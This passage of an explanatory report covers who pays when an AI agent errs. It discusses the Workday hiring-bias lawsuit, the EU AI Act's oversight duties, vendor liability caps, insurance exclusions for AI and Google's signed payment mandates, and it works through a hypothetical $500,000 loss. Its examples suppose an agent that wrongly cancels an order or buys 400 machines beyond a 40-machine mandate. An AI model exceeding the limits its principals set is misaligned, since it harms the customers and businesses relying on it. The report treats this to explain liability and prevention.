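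The 2024 order didn't find that Workday's tools discriminated, or even that they made the decisions, because a judge who decides a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Workday denies both. In a statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, it says its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control". But according to the complaint, Workday's website advertised that it could speed up hiring by "automatically dispositioning" candidates or moving them forward.

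Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that Lin conditionally certified the age claims as a collective action in May 2025, allowing other applicants to receive notice and join. She considered common evidence suitable for deciding the central question of whether the system disproportionately harmed applicants over 40. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* adds that Workday could later try to show that the applicants' situations were too different for the claims to proceed collectively.

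HR Dive reports that in 2026 Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees. Law360 reported in July that she had refused Workday's request for an immediate appeal on that issue. In June she let claims under California's employment discrimination law continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she held that Workday's liability under that law would rest on its own conduct on employers' behalf, and that the plaintiffs wouldn't first have to prove its customers liable. The plaintiffs still have to prove their claims.

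Hoff (2026) reports in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* that the plaintiffs asked in September for class status on their claims of age, sex, disability and race discrimination. On 10 November, Workday opposed this request and asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She plans a March hearing on class certification, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. She had not ruled on breaking up the group as of 12 November, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

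Workday mainly argues that each customer sets up and uses the software differently and makes its own decisions. It also says nobody has shown that its tools assessed most of the applications. If the main argument succeeds, thousands of people may have to bring separate cases, which few could afford. That argument also makes the customers' human review important evidence. An employer that read each application could say it made the decision itself, which would be harder for one that accepted every automated rejection.

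These rulings don't free employers from liability. Lin cited an earlier Supreme Court opinion that employers can't avoid their duties by delegating discriminatory programmes to others. The rulings also don't create a general right to sue AI vendors. They depend on the wording of employment laws, so the café chain couldn't use them against the firm that sold the retailer its agent.

### A duty to oversee and a duty to pay

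The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, ignore or override its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and normally keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

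These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under the Act, such systems include software that screens job applicants, with some exceptions, but probably not an agent that issues shop refunds.

The duties also don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. The revised product liability rules will therefore apply to new recruitment software for about a year before the Act's oversight duties do.

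A deployer that breaks Article 26 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The fine goes to public authorities, so a rejected applicant who wants compensation has to rely on another law, such as her country's rules against discrimination. The lack of an overseer could help her prove that the company was careless.

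A company can also meet its oversight duty and still have to pay. If the retailer appoints a trained, well-supported team leader and she approves the wrong cancellation, the café chain still doesn't have its machines. An approval is therefore a poor defence to a contract claim, but it may help against a negligence claim if the reviewer had a realistic chance of noticing the error.

### What the deployer can recover from its suppliers

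After paying a customer, the deployer can seek to recover the loss under its contract with the vendor or model developer. A liability cap limits how much the supplier must pay. An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of certain claims by outsiders. Other clauses state what the deployer must do itself.

The table compares the standard terms in use in 2025 at Anthropic, OpenAI and Salesforce, an American software company that sells customer service agents. A deployer should check the version it signed, since suppliers change these terms and large customers often negotiate their own.

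| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability cap | Fees from the previous 12 months | Fees from the previous 12 months | Fees for the service concerned from the previous 12 months |
| Main indemnity | Intellectual property claims over the service and its outputs | Intellectual property claims over the service and, for some products, its outputs | Intellectual property claims over the service |
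| Customer's duties | Decide whether outputs suit the use and where a person should review them | Check that outputs are accurate and suitable, with human review where appropriate | Answer for its users' compliance and for the accuracy and legality of its data |

Under a cap of this kind, a retailer that pays its supplier $100,000 a year can recover up to $100,000, while a small shop that pays $20 a month can recover up to $240, even if the agent does the same damage. The cap depends on the price of the software, which may have little to do with how much money the agent can move.

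The indemnities would help if an artist sued the retailer because the agent had copied her work in an advertisement, but they don't help with a cancelled order. The retailer's duties as customer can also make recovery harder, because the supplier can reply that the retailer agreed to decide where human review was needed and chose none.

The retailer might recover even less than the cap. It first has to prove that the supplier broke the contract, and suppliers often promise little about what a model will output. All three sets of terms also exclude certain indirect losses and lost profits. The retailer could argue that its payment to the café chain is a direct loss, but the supplier would answer that the payment only passes on the chain's lost profit.

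A liability cap in a contract between two companies doesn't normally limit the claim of someone who never agreed to it. If Mobley wins, for example, a cap in Workday's contracts with employers shouldn't reduce what Workday owes him. Vendors therefore have a reason to resist direct claims even when their contracts protect them well against customers' claims.

A deployer with some bargaining power should ask for a higher liability cap for specific failures that the vendor controls. The retailer could ask its vendor to pay up to $1 million if the software proceeds after a refusal or exceeds a limit set in the runtime. A vendor is more likely to accept this than unlimited liability for every mistake the model makes, because the vendor can test whether its software stops after a refusal.

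### Insurance

The retailer's ordinary business insurance may not pay for the café chain's loss, even if the policy doesn't mention AI. In the United States, a general liability policy mainly covers bodily injury, property damage and certain other wrongs, such as defamation. A customer's lost profit after a cancelled order is none of these. Errors and omissions insurance, which covers financial losses from mistakes in a company's services, is a better fit, though it often excludes some contract claims.

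Insurers have also begun to exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which writes standard forms that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. Depending on the form, these exclusions remove cover for injury, damage or other listed wrongs arising from generative AI. The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions. It applies to claims based on the actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI.

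Small differences in an exclusion's wording can decide who pays. Under an exclusion for any use of AI, the insurer could refuse the café chain's claim even if a team leader had approved the cancellation. Under an exclusion for AI-generated content, the retailer could argue that the loss came from an action, not content, and the insurer would reply that a language model had generated the tool call. The retailer should ask its insurer in writing before launch whether the policy covers a wrong action by its agent, and ask again at each renewal, when the insurer can add an exclusion.

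Some insurers offer cover specifically for AI. Armilla, a Canadian company, announced a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in April 2025 for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected, for example because it invents facts or becomes less accurate over time. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018.

Cover that depends on the agent's performance needs a measured baseline. If the retailer's agent handled 99% of orders correctly before the policy began and still does, one disastrous cancellation may fall within the expected error rate and not trigger a payment. A policy that covers claims from customers would suit the retailer better. The retailer should check the policy's limit, how much of each loss it must pay itself, and any condition about human review. If the insurer assumes that a person approves every cancellation, a later change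 to the agent's settings could put the cover at risk.

### Signed payment mandates

When an agent buys something, the buyer, the seller and the bank may disagree about what the buyer authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records the authorisation in mandates. A mandate is a digital document with a cryptographic signature, which shows whose key signed it and whether anyone has changed it since.

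The first version had three kinds of mandate. If the buyer is present, she signs a cart mandate for the exact goods and price after the seller has signed the same cart. If she wants the agent to buy later without her, she signs an intent mandate, which describes what she wants and can limit the sellers, the products and the time. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present.

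Suppose the café chain's manager signs an intent mandate that lets her agent buy 40 coffee machines for up to $1,200 each before Friday. If the agent orders 400, anyone can compare the order with the mandate and see that the agent exceeded its limit. If she instead signed a cart containing 400 machines, the record supports the seller. It proves that the cart was signed with her key, but not that she noticed the quantity was 400 instead of 40.

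A loosely worded mandate proves less. If she asks for "good machines for small cafés" and the agent buys a model that is too slow, the parties can still disagree about whether it followed her instructions. Someone who steals her device might also be able to sign a mandate in her name.

The protocol provides evidence for a dispute, but card network rules, contracts and local law determine who pays. It covers purchases, so it wouldn't have recorded whether anyone at the retailer authorised the agent to cancel the café chain's order. The retailer needs its own approval record for that.

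### A $500,000 loss

Suppose a court orders the retailer to pay the café chain the whole $500,000. The vendor's contract caps its liability at $100,000, and the retailer's insurance policy excludes harm from AI. Even if the vendor pays the full cap, the retailer bears the remaining $400,000:

*$500,000 − $100,000 from the vendor − $0 from the insurer = $400,000*

That is the least the retailer can lose on these terms, not counting its legal costs. The table shows how the result changes with different contracts and insurance. The dedicated policy in the third row pays up to $250,000 after the retailer has borne the first $25,000 of what the vendor doesn't pay.

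| Situation | Vendor pays | Insurer pays | Retailer bears | Café chain bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor pays its full cap | $100,000 | $0 | $400,000 | $0 |
| The vendor's exclusion of lost profits applies | $0 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| The vendor pays its cap and the retailer has dedicated cover | $100,000 | $250,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| The retailer's contract with the chain limits its own liability to $200,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

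In the last row, the retailer's contract shifts most of the loss to a customer who had no control over the agent. A court may enforce such a limit on liability between businesses, but consumer protection laws often restrict similar terms in contracts with households. The customer may also switch to another retailer.

The café chain can demand its money from the retailer as soon as it wins, but the retailer may need a year or more to recover anything from the vendor. A small deployer could run out of cash in the meantime, and a young vendor may have closed by the time the retailer wins its own claim.

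The retailer can use the $400,000 loss to decide how much to spend on prevention. If one in 10,000 of the agent's cancellations of large business orders is wrong and costs the retailer that much, even a $2 review that caught only 13.6% of these mistakes would prevent an average of about $5.44 in losses per cancellation. The refund limits in the retailer's authority record wouldn't have prevented the loss, because cancelling an order isn't a refund. The owner should add a rule that the agent can't cancel a business order until a person has confirmed it with the customer.
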